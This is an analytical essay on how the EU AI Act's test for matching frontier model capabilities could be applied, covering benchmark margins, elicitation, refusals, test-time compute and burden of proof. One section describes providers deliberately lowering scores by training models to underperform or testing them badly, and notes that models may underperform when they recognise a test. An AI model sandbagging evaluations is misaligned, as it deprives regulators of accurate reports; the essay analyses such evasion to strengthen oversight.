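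In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that traces of protein did not rule out substantial equivalence unless scientists could identify a risk of dangerous effects on health. Differences in composition were acceptable if they had no effect on public health, so the permitted difference depended on its health effects rather than the amount of protein. A country could still suspend sales as a precaution if it had evidence of a specific risk, even without a complete risk assessment.

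The Court of Justice of the European Union also explained that substantial equivalence is a method of comparison, not a safety assessment. A food that fails the comparison isn't necessarily unsafe, but it has to undergo a safety assessment. Similarly, a model that matches the frontier under the AI Act isn't necessarily dangerous, but its provider has to assess the risks.

Thirteen days after the judgment, the EU adopted *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003*, which ended the notification procedure for genetically modified foods. The regulation described substantial equivalence as a key step in assessing safety but "not a safety assessment in itself", and it required a scientific evaluation of all such foods. Substantial equivalence could still be used as evidence, but it no longer exempted a food from assessment.

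### Reversed incentives

In all these regimes, companies want their products to match the reference because a match gives them easier access to the market. Regulators mainly worry about false matches, so they presume the product is different and make the company prove otherwise. Under the AI Act, a match brings extra duties, so a provider will usually prefer its model to fall short. But a company that advertises its model as the best in the world may find it embarrassing to argue that the model is behind.

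Using the null hypothesis from medicines would therefore have the opposite effect in AI. Presuming a difference protects patients from an unproven drug, but it would keep a model out of the stricter rules until it was proven to match the frontier. To be equally cautious, the regulator would have to presume that a model matches the frontier and require proof that it falls short. The compute presumption already works roughly this way for models above the threshold.

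However, a regulator that presumed a match for every model would burden many small providers. It could balance the two errors by comparing how bad they are. If missing a frontier-level model is four times as bad as wrongly including a weaker one, the regulator should include a model in the class whenever the chance of a match is above 20%. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The candidate with the noisy result has an 84% chance of a match, so it would be in the class either way, although it fails the non-inferiority test.

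In the older regimes, similarity to the reference product is also reassuring, because doctors or consumers have experience with that product. Frontier models have no comparable record of safe use, and similarity to them is the reason for concern.

The frontier also moves, and a frontier model may be out of date in months, while a reference drug is much the same substance 20 years later. Drug regulators worry when an established treatment's effect has changed since the trials they used to set the margin. With AI models this happens all the time, so a margin would need regular review even if the benchmark stayed the same.

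### Points, months or risk

A margin in benchmark points is the easiest to test, but a point represents a larger difference in capability near the top of a benchmark. On Ho and colleagues' curve, the gap between 93% and 98% represents about 6.5 times as much capability as the gap between 50% and 55%. Setting the margin on a capability scale like theirs would correct for this, if the regulator kept the scale fixed.

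A margin in months is based on how long ago the frontier was at the candidate's level. It is easy to explain and adjusts to the speed of progress on different tests. At the rates given earlier, a five-point shortfall is about three weeks of progress on SWE-Bench Pro but two months on Humanity's Last Exam. It also means that a model falls out of range as others improve. With a 90-day margin, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have matched the frontier on Raschka's November estimate but not on his December one.

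The drawback is that a fixed number of months allows a larger shortfall when progress is fast. A three-month lag meant a gap of about 21 points on SWE-Bench Pro when scores were rising rapidly, but it would mean almost no gap during a plateau. Developers also release models at irregular intervals, so a lag can depend on a rival's launch date.

A margin in risk would be the largest shortfall that makes no material difference to the harm a model could cause. This is the nearest equivalent to a medically acceptable difference, and it fits the Act's purpose best. The same margin in risk can correspond to very different margins in points. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and the model must complete all of them. If the reference model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and the candidate 90% of the time, their chances of completing the attack are 60% and 35%. If the rates are 45% and 40%,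 both chances are below 0.1%. The five-point gap per step therefore makes a material difference only in the stronger pair.

Nobody can yet set a general margin this way, because benchmark scores don't translate reliably into harm. Article 3(64) also compares capabilities, so a provider could object if the Commission compared risk directly instead. The Commission could instead follow the practice for medicines, where the margin is set in units that a trial can measure and justified by the consequences for patients. For AI, this would mean a margin on a capability scale, supported by experiments on how much models of different strengths help with dangerous tasks. Until those experiments exist, the Commission would have to defend a margin of five points as a policy choice.

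## How hard must testers try to bring out a model's abilities?

A five-point margin is of little use if two competent testers can get scores ten points apart from the same model. Such differences often come from elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. It involves:

- prompts, the instructions that tell the model what to do and how to answer;
- tools, such as web search or a way to run code;
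- the harness (or scaffold), the software that lets a model work as an agent by controlling what it sees and carrying out its commands;
- repeated attempts, and the rule for scoring them;
- fine-tuning, further training that changes the model itself.

Testers also choose how much computing a model gets while it answers, which is a large subject of its own.

### How far elicitation moves a score

Prompts seem to matter little on exam questions. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-diamond with different prompts and temperatures. The test is so short that this spread could be due to chance.

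*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint evaluation by government testers from several countries and the European Commission. The testers ran two unnamed models on hacking exercises and found that neither rewording the prompt nor removing a single tool had a statistically significant effect. Without their tool for running Python, the models ran it from the command line, which used many more tokens.

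Repeated attempts made more difference. On the easier exercises, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57%. The first model's average success rate was 67.5%. If it solved its inconsistent tasks half the time on average, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would raise its score to about 92%.

For tests of agents, Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice. Changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on general office-assistant tasks and found a gap of 28 points between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. This probably overstates the effect of the harness alone, because the simplest harness had different tools from the other two. Counting runs stopped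 by a software defect as failures also reduces the gap to 14 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects when they ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers already use. Where the data could put an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. Swapping harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the test unchanged. One likely reason is that all three harnesses were mature products. The choice of harness can matter more when the model works under tighter limits. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted how much text a model could see at once and compared two versions of one harness. The version that shortened old tool output and responded when the model got stuck raised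 the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The interface used to connect to a model can also affect the result. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that scores on one agent test differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used standard one. None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, which could add to the effects.

### Three standards of effort

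Under a standard of equal conditions, every model gets the same prompts, tools and harness. Under best effort, testers get the highest score they can from each model, even if that means using different software for different models. Under realistic effort, they do what an actual user or attacker could do.

Suppose that the reference model is available only through its provider's online service, while anyone can download the candidate. With a five-point margin, invented scores on a cyber test might look like this:

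| Conditions | Reference | Candidate | Gap | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same basic harness for both | 66 | 63 | 3 | Yes |
| Best effort for both | 80 | 71 | 9 | No |
| Realistic attacker | 72 | 70 | 2 | Yes |
| Reference at its best, candidate in the basic harness | 80 | 63 | 17 | No |

Best-effort testing widens the gap here because the reference model gains more from better software. The attacker narrows it by fine-tuning the downloaded candidate, which is impossible with the reference model. The last row, which mixes two standards, is the easiest comparison for a provider to make because it needs only a rival's published launch score and a quick test of the provider's own model. It is also the least reliable. On Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking in its worst harness would not match the same model in its best harness.

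Testing models under equal conditions is cheap and easy to defend, but a harness may suit one model better than another. Liu and Han found that OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another, so requiring it would favour the second model over the first. However, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, ranked in the same order in a shared harness, each company's own harness and OpenCode. The choice of harness could still change the verdict, because the average score of Moonshot's Kimi over three runs was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in the shared one. If the maximum score is 1, that is 5.5 points, more than the whole margin.

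Best-effort testing fits the word "capabilities" most closely, because a test done with little effort sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. However, a best-effort score also partly reflects the tester's skill and resources. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two models in its time-horizon study and much less on the others. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built harnesses for a weaker model. On one platform, the weaker model's score rose by 0.31 with harnesses built by stronger models, compared with 0.17 with harnesses it built itself. Some of the best harnesses exploited regularities in the benchmark's questions, which would not help with a real task.

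Realistic effort fits the Act's concern with foreseeable harm, but someone has to decide which attacker to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the actors it is worried about. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point and wanted to know what resources it had assumed.

A sensible compromise would be to run both models in the same few good harnesses and use each model's best result. Neither model's score would then depend on a single harness, and testers would have little room to tailor the harness to the benchmark. Picking the best of a few results inflates scores slightly, but for both models. For hazardous abilities, testers should also fine-tune any model that attackers could fine-tune.

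### Whose results set the line?

A high default score is good evidence that the candidate matches the reference model, but a low one does not by itself prove that it falls short, because Article 3(64) requires "recorded" capabilities only of the reference model.

The reference model's score depends on how it is tested. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits it uses for *SWE-bench Verified*, and scores improved significantly. If a regulator had tested a candidate with the new setup but taken the reference score from the old one, the candidate would have received credit for improvements in the setup. Epoch AI avoided this problem by retesting key models.

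A provider's launch score may be genuine and still depend on that provider's software. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 by running the model in OpenAI's own coding agent. Although the score is good evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do, it is a poor basis for judging a candidate model tested in a basic harness.

Academic papers are a weaker source. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of published evaluations and found that the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Among papers that gave a test date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so missing dates may explain part of the larger figure. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

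From these sources, a provider that wants to stay out of the class would cite a rival's launch score, and a regulator that wants to include the model could cite a low academic score for that rival. The best solution is for the Commission to run both models itself and publish the settings. The results would then be "recorded" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the provider could try to reproduce them.

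### Basic tools or the state of the art

Hobbhahn and colleagues favour testing all models under the same conditions. For exam questions, they specify that models should reason step by step without worked examples. For agent tests, they suggest a basic harness with a command line, Python and a tool for editing files. They argue that the regulator needs to measure only the relative difference between models, so the harness does not have to be the best possible, although the setup should not lag too far behind current practice. The regulator could supply the complete software so that every provider runs the same test.

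The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for systemic-risk models, requires much more. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, such as adjusting its tools and harness or fine-tuning it. Their testing must match both the skills of relevant attackers and the model's expected use, including the products it will be built into. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, compared with the three days that Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for a benchmark. Some companies already report such work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in weapons-related tests, giving credit if any of five attempts succeeds.

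The two documents differ mainly because they have different purposes. The Code is about how much harm a model could do, so an underestimate is dangerous. In a ranking, an underestimate doesn't matter if it affects both models equally. But models gain different amounts from good elicitation, so the basic test is reliable only when the gap between the models is too large for better software to close. The proportionality argument that Knowledge4Policy summarises supports starting with the basic harness and running more thorough tests only when the result is close.

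The Code formally applies after classification, and the duties apply even while a provider contests it. A signatory might therefore submit a weak score from basic testing with its argument against classification, then report much stronger results under the Code a few months later. The Commission should ask for both sets of results.

The Code also has a comparison similar to the parity test. Signatories can do less testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. The new model's scores on general and risk-specific benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. As in a parity dispute, the provider benefits from a low score. The Code therefore requires a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty and enough knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture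 and safeguards. Providers rarely have that knowledge of models other than their own.

### Safeguards and refusals

Many models refuse dangerous requests. If testers score each refusal as a failure, a model with strong safeguards looks less capable than it is. Suppose a candidate model gets 200 cyber tasks, refuses 40 and solves 112 of the other 160. It scores 56% if refusals count as failures and 70% if testers leave them out. If the reference score is 72% and the margin is five points, the candidate counts as a match only when refusals are left out.

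The European Commission's guidelines do not specify which method to use, but their rule against counting mitigations favours leaving refusals out of the capability score. Applying that rule to test conditions is an inference, because it formally addresses the argument that a model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The inference is strong, since if safeguards cannot remove a capable model from the systemic-risk class, a provider should not be able to get the same result by letting them lower the model's score.

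Testing a version that does not refuse is better than leaving refusals out of the score, because models may refuse the hardest tasks most often. In the example, the score without safeguards could be from 56% to 76%. The Code already says that evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the results.

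The reference model needs the same treatment, because refusals would lower its score and make it too easy to match. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hazardous tasks, so comparing it with a closed model that had refused some would unfairly favor GLM-5.2.

It is harder to classify the removal of dangerous biology from a model's training data. The provider could argue that the model lacks the capability, while the Commission could treat the removal as a mitigation. Article 3(64) supports the provider's view if the model really lacks the knowledge. But if a little fine-tuning restores the ability, the removal is closer to a mitigation, especially when anyone can download the model.

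### When a provider wants a low score

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways a provider could get lighter regulation by scoring poorly. It could train the model to do worse, either in general or on a heavily weighted benchmark, or it could leave the model unchanged and test it badly. They also propose a ban on training with the test questions, which they would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to enforce.

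They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers will think less of a model with low scores. This works for published results, but less well for a score that a provider sends only to the Commission or a forecast about a model that does not exist yet. A provider could advertise one result and submit another, although the Commission could easily compare them.

Testing a model badly is the harder problem, because each choice may look reasonable. A provider could use a simple harness and a standard interface, and allow the model a single attempt. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine such choices each preserved 95% of a model's performance, the model would show only 63% of its full performance. The calculation assumes the effects are independent, which they are not, but it illustrates how a model that could score 80% might score about 50% without any one obvious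 trick.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider claims to have used. This would catch false or careless reporting, but not an honest report of a weak method. The rule would be stronger if it also covered better results from any method that ordinary users already have. Under the guidelines, the Commission can also reverse a decision in the provider's favour if the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

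Models themselves may also underperform when they are able to recognise a test, and the Code requires signatories to minimise that risk.

### What access can the Commission demand?

The Commission can check a provider's results only if it can run the model properly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what it can demand when it evaluates a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Depending on the purpose, Article 2 allows access to:

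- the model through a programming interface, or internally at the provider;
- its source code and parameters;
- the infrastructure that runs it;
- the state of the system during a test, which evaluators may inspect and change.

The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's employees have. It can set minimum speeds, and the provider must remove any constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The regulation does not mention model versions without safeguards, but these provisions would support a request for such a version if employees use one. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, which would help keep test questions secret.

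These powers are enough to test the candidate thoroughly. Testing the reference model is harder. Article 92 allows evaluations to check a provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks, and using one company's model as a benchmark for another's doesn't clearly serve either purpose. The Commission might have to test the reference model as a paying customer, with its safeguards on, and account for the difference in test conditions.

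The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Act's scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because people with recent experience of eliciting frontier models' abilities may well have gained it by working for the companies that make them. Experts must also protect confidential information. A provider can object to an expert, but the regulation allows the Commission to end an appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

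### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is separately developing standards for the outside evaluators that providers hire under the Code. In July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. It published its response to their comments in October as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

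On 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long the evaluators should stay, whether they should see models the provider uses only internally, and when the provider may delay or redact their findings.

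An embedded evaluator could learn which harness the company's engineers use and whether its internal scores are higher than the published ones. If evaluators were free to share what they learned, the Commission would have a much better record of what the leading models can do. But the AI Office is planning these evaluations for models already in the systemic-risk class, so they would do little to expose a provider that had kept its model out of that class by testing it badly.

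## How much computing should a model get while answering?

Once testers have settled on prompts, tools and a harness, they still have to decide how long the model may work on each task. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token takes computation. The total that a model uses while answering is its test-time compute. Testers can increase it through:

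- reasoning modes, settings that make the model write more working before it answers;
- token budgets, the limits at which the software stops the model;
- parallel attempts, in which the model starts the same task several times and a vote or a check picks the answer.

SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, lists five reasoning levels for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from "non-reasoning" to "xhigh", and describes them as a trade-off between cost and capability. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same at every level.

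With parallel attempts, the scoring rule matters as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a model finds the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With five independent attempts, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, and at least one attempt is right 99% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, voting would lower its score to 32%, but at least one attempt would still be right 92% of the time. Giving credit when any attempt is right makes sense if the user can check the answers, but not if the user has to guess which of the five to trust.

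One set of weights therefore has a curve of scores, and a published score is one point on it.

### What current curves look like

On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same gain. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 2 million tokens, and the three after that another 4 million.

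Some abilities appear only at large token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of tasks, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

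The effect of extra computing varies a lot between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models with much larger computing budgets than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
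| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The compute budget can affect a parity finding because some models gain far more than others from extra compute. On the first two benchmarks, the spread around the average gain was 10 to 11 points. AISI finds that newer models generally benefit more, so a small budget can make an older or weaker candidate look closer to the frontier than it is.

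Scores also depend on how the budget is used. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total between ten short attempts instead of one long one, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose by only three points, and three of the newer models did worse, although that test had just 12 tasks. Telling models whether each answer was correct increased the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. A regulator that specified only a number of tokens would leave these choices to the tester.

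### The DeepSeek-R1 case

A budget can also be so small that a strong model scores poorly. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, which ranked 31st of 33 models in the Joint Research Centre example, with a total of −2.66. As Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge, it kept running out of tokens, and the scoring counted missing answers as wrong.

R1 got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would give about 25%. If it did at least as well as guessing on the questions it finished, it finished no more than 28% of them. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, ranks 32nd, with 1.5% on GPQA-diamond but 80.5% on the HumanEval programming tasks. It may also have left many questions unfinished. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't discuss its score, but they warn that they may have missed other special cases.

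A regulator that relied on this table would leave R1 out of the systemic-risk class. If the regulator had used R1 as the reference model, 31 of the 33 models would have matched it.

The proposal's test procedure would not prevent this from happening again. For each exam, it specifies step-by-step reasoning, the temperature and the number of runs, but not a token limit. A provider that wanted a low score could choose a small limit and still follow the procedure.

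Ignoring unfinished answers is a poor solution. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with limits of 64 to 4,096 tokens. On a set of 500 mathematics problems at the highest limit, GPT-OSS 20B led with 71% when unfinished answers counted as wrong. On the problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. But models tend to finish the easier problems, so the second comparison is weak evidence of how they perform on hard ones. It would be better to raise the limit until the software cuts off almost no answers, and to publish the share that it still cuts off.

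### When two curves cross

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that the best model changed with the budget on all three of their benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% with 256 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92%, 12 points ahead of the next model. These budgets are far smaller than the millions of tokens that agents use, so the results show that rankings can change with the budget, but not how often they do at the frontier.

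More tokens can also make a model's answers worse. Depending on the model and the benchmark, models answered 3% to 19% of questions correctly at one token limit but incorrectly at a higher one, even after the researchers accounted for cut-off answers.

In the invented example below, the candidate is better at quick answers and the reference model makes better use of long ones.

| Tokens per task | Candidate | Reference | Gap | Match within five points? |
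|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 52 | 44 | +8 | Yes |
| 1 million | 60 | 58 | +2 | Yes |
| 10 million | 66 | 72 | −6 | No |
| 100 million | 68 | 80 | −12 | No |
| 1 billion | 68 | 80 | −12 | No |

If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget between these points, the two models score the same at about 1.8 million tokens, and the candidate stops matching at about 7.5 million. Swapping the two models' labels makes the candidate the one that reasons at length, so it is eight points behind with 100,000 tokens and 12 points ahead with 100 million.

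### Four ways to choose the budget

A regulator could give both models the same number of tokens, spend the same amount on each, use each model's highest available setting, or increase the budget until scores stop rising. Suppose the candidate costs $1 per million tokens and its top setting allows 100 million tokens per task, while the reference model costs $10 per million and its top setting allows 10 million. Testers can exceed both limits with their own software.

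| Rule | Candidate | Reference | Gap | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens, 1 million | 60 | 58 | +2 | Yes |
| Equal tokens, 10 million | 66 | 72 | −6 | No |
| Equal cost, $10 per task | 66 | 58 | +8 | Yes |
| Equal cost, $100 per task | 68 | 72 | −4 | Yes |
| Highest available setting | 68 | 72 | −4 | Yes |
| Where scores stop rising | 68 | 80 | −12 | No |

The simplest rule is to give every model the same number of tokens. AISI sets a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one set of cyber tests to keep models comparable, and because without the cap they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI accepts that the cap understates what models can do. A shared token limit also only roughly equalizes the work models do, since they divide text into tokens differently and larger models generally do more computation per token.

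Giving each model the same dollar budget avoids comparing tokens, but makes the result depend on prices. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ran the same tasks with caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50, assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% output. At that ratio and the prices in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ignoring discounts for reused text, a dollar would buy about 89,000 tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra and 357,000 from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Raising the cap helped most for models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, so results under a low cap partly reflect price.

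Models can compare very differently depending on whether computing is measured in tokens or cost. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used 58 million output tokens on one set of tests and cost $2,486, while GPT-5.2 used 130 million and cost $2,304. Artificial Analysis found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the two cost about the same. Cost is useful for judging who could afford to misuse a model, but Article 3(64) does not mention it, and a provider could make its model look weaker by raising the price.

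Artificial Analysis generally ranks models at their highest setting. This is practical because the provider has already chosen the setting. But one company's "max" and another's "high" may use very different amounts of computing, and a provider could delay releasing its top setting until after the Commission had decided. The top setting may also improve scores only slightly. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on a set of abstract puzzles at $15.72 per task, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% at $1.90.

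Testing until scores stop rising fits the word "capabilities" best, because it measures what a model can do rather than what its provider sells or a customer can afford. McFadyen and colleagues consider scores nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. On HealthBench, scores for all six models were nearly flat within 16,000 tokens, but all ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

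Such a test could be expensive. AISI's cyber set has 71 tasks, each attempted five times. If every attempt used 50 million tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the test would cost about $200,000 on the same assumptions as above. Attempts that succeed early would reduce the cost, but it would still be far above the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

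A regulator would not always need both full curves. If testers count a task as solved once the model has produced a correct answer, a larger budget can't lower the score. They can then prove a shortfall by finding where the candidate levels off and showing that the reference model scores more than five points higher at some budget. In the example, the candidate levels off at 68, so they could stop testing the reference model once it passed 73, at about 13 million tokens. To prove a match, they would also have to find where the reference model levels off.

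McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal computing budgets over a wide shared range. This is also the best basis for a parity test. Testing should continue until the models' scores level off or a larger budget could not change the verdict. If neither happens with the computing available, the regulator should report the result as unsettled above the largest budget tested.

### Does "model" include its settings?

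A provider could object that the Act classifies models, while long reasoning, voting and tools belong to the system around them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions and found the boundary between models and systems unclear, including in the AI Act. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, software that runs a model ten times and takes a vote on the answers is not part of the model.

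The definition helps decide which company is responsible for which component, but it can't determine how to test a model. Weights do nothing until someone runs them, and every "recorded" capability comes from running them with some combination of settings and software. A regulator that excluded settings and software would have no capabilities to compare.

The European Commission's guidelines support a wider reading. The Commission interprets "model" in a "broad sense", so a provider's later versions count as the same model. This passage is mainly about stages of training, not settings, but it would stop a provider from treating a version trained to reason for longer as a separate model. More directly, the Commission advises providers to include "expected tool use" and "expected context length" among the information that may bear on capability, which it would have little reason to do if only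 the weights counted.

The regulator should include reasoning modes when measuring a model's capabilities, since the provider trains the model to use them and sells them as part of the model. Parallel attempts should count when the provider's service runs them and returns one answer, and ordinary tools such as a command line should count when the provider expects customers to use them. A customer's private database or specialised product is better treated as part of a system. Testers need to give the reference model the same kinds of help, or they will be comparing a system with a model.

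If anyone can download a model, the computing offered by the provider's own service is a poor limit for testing it, because users can run as many attempts as they can pay for. The same is partly true of closed models, since a customer can send a question ten times and take the most common answer. A regulator could also test both models being compared with a simple, published form of parallel sampling and report those results separately.

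The compute presumption does not capture this source of capability, because the computing that customers use to get answers does not count towards 10^25 operations. Caputo argues that, with reasoning models, the threshold may miss the real source of capability unless regulators stretch its wording quite far. A provider could use less training compute than the threshold and still produce a model that reaches the frontier, but only when it reasons for a long time. That model would meet the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a), but a test at its default setting might not show this.

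### Can a price cut create a match?

A given level of performance can become much cheaper within about a year. ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $200 per task. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47 per task. The two models have different weights, so the drop reflects progress in models as well as lower prices.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind GPT-6 Astra, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost. A score of 57 had been one point behind the leader in Artificial Analysis' index three weeks earlier, but GPT-6.2 Astra had since reached 62. GPT-6.2 Sol had therefore matched a past frontier, while Article 3(64) requires a comparison with the current one.

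If the weights stay the same, a price cut can change a finding only when the rule depends on cost. In the invented example, suppose the regulator sets the threshold at 65 points and the budget at $10 per task. At $10 per million tokens, the candidate gets 1 million tokens and scores 60. If its price falls by 90%, it gets 10 million tokens and scores 66, so it would enter the systemic-risk class on the day of the price cut. If other companies host the model, its provider might not know this had happened.

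A price fall across the industry could have the opposite effect. If both models cost $10 per million tokens and the budget is $10, the candidate leads 60 to 58. If both prices fall by 90%, each model gets 10 million tokens and the candidate trails 66 to 72, so it would no longer match even though neither model had changed.

Fixing the budget in tokens avoids these results, but affordability still matters when choosing that budget. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm, and as prices fall during the model's life, a criminal may become able to afford a budget that only a large company can afford today. That is a reason to include expensive settings from the start.

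The date of a finding can also depend on when someone pays for a larger test. If testers give an existing reference model ten times as many tokens and it does better, the recorded frontier rises without any new release. A provider that notifies before training faces a similar uncertainty because it must forecast how its model's score will rise with test-time compute as well as with training. A forecast based on one small compute budget could underestimate a model that improves mainly when it has longer to work.

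In each decision, the Commission should therefore state the token range, settings and date of the results it relied on. A new top setting that allows ten times the tested budget would probably count as a substantial change that obliges a provider to notify again. A price cut probably would not, unless the decision had relied on cost.

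## Who must prove parity, and how closely would the EU courts check?

When two models are close in capability, the result can depend on who has to prove what. Under the AI Act, that varies with how a model comes to be classified as having systemic risk.

| Situation | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| The model's training compute is above 10^25 operations | The provider has to show that the model does not match the frontier |
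| The Commission designates a model | The Commission has to show equivalent capabilities or impact |
| The provider asks for reassessment of a designation | The provider has to give new reasons |
| The Commission fines a provider for neglecting the extra duties | The Commission has to prove the infringement |

A provider that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore has to disprove parity, while one that used 0.9 × 10^25 can leave the Commission to prove it, even if their models have identical scores. The second provider may still owe the duties, but in a dispute any doubt is resolved in its favour. In a case about a fine, the Commission could probably rely on the compute presumption to show that the duties applied.

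### A standard borrowed from platform law

Above the compute threshold, the European Commission expects "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52 of the AI Act, which requires sufficiently substantiated arguments to "demonstrate" that, "exceptionally", a model presents no systemic risk. The word comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The Commission's sentence on the burden of proof also follows a DMA recital almost word for word, including the plural "quantitative thresholds", though the compute presumption has only one threshold.

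The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards competitors and users, if it passes certain size thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can argue that it should not count as a gatekeeper despite its size. If its arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. Otherwise, it can reject the arguments immediately.

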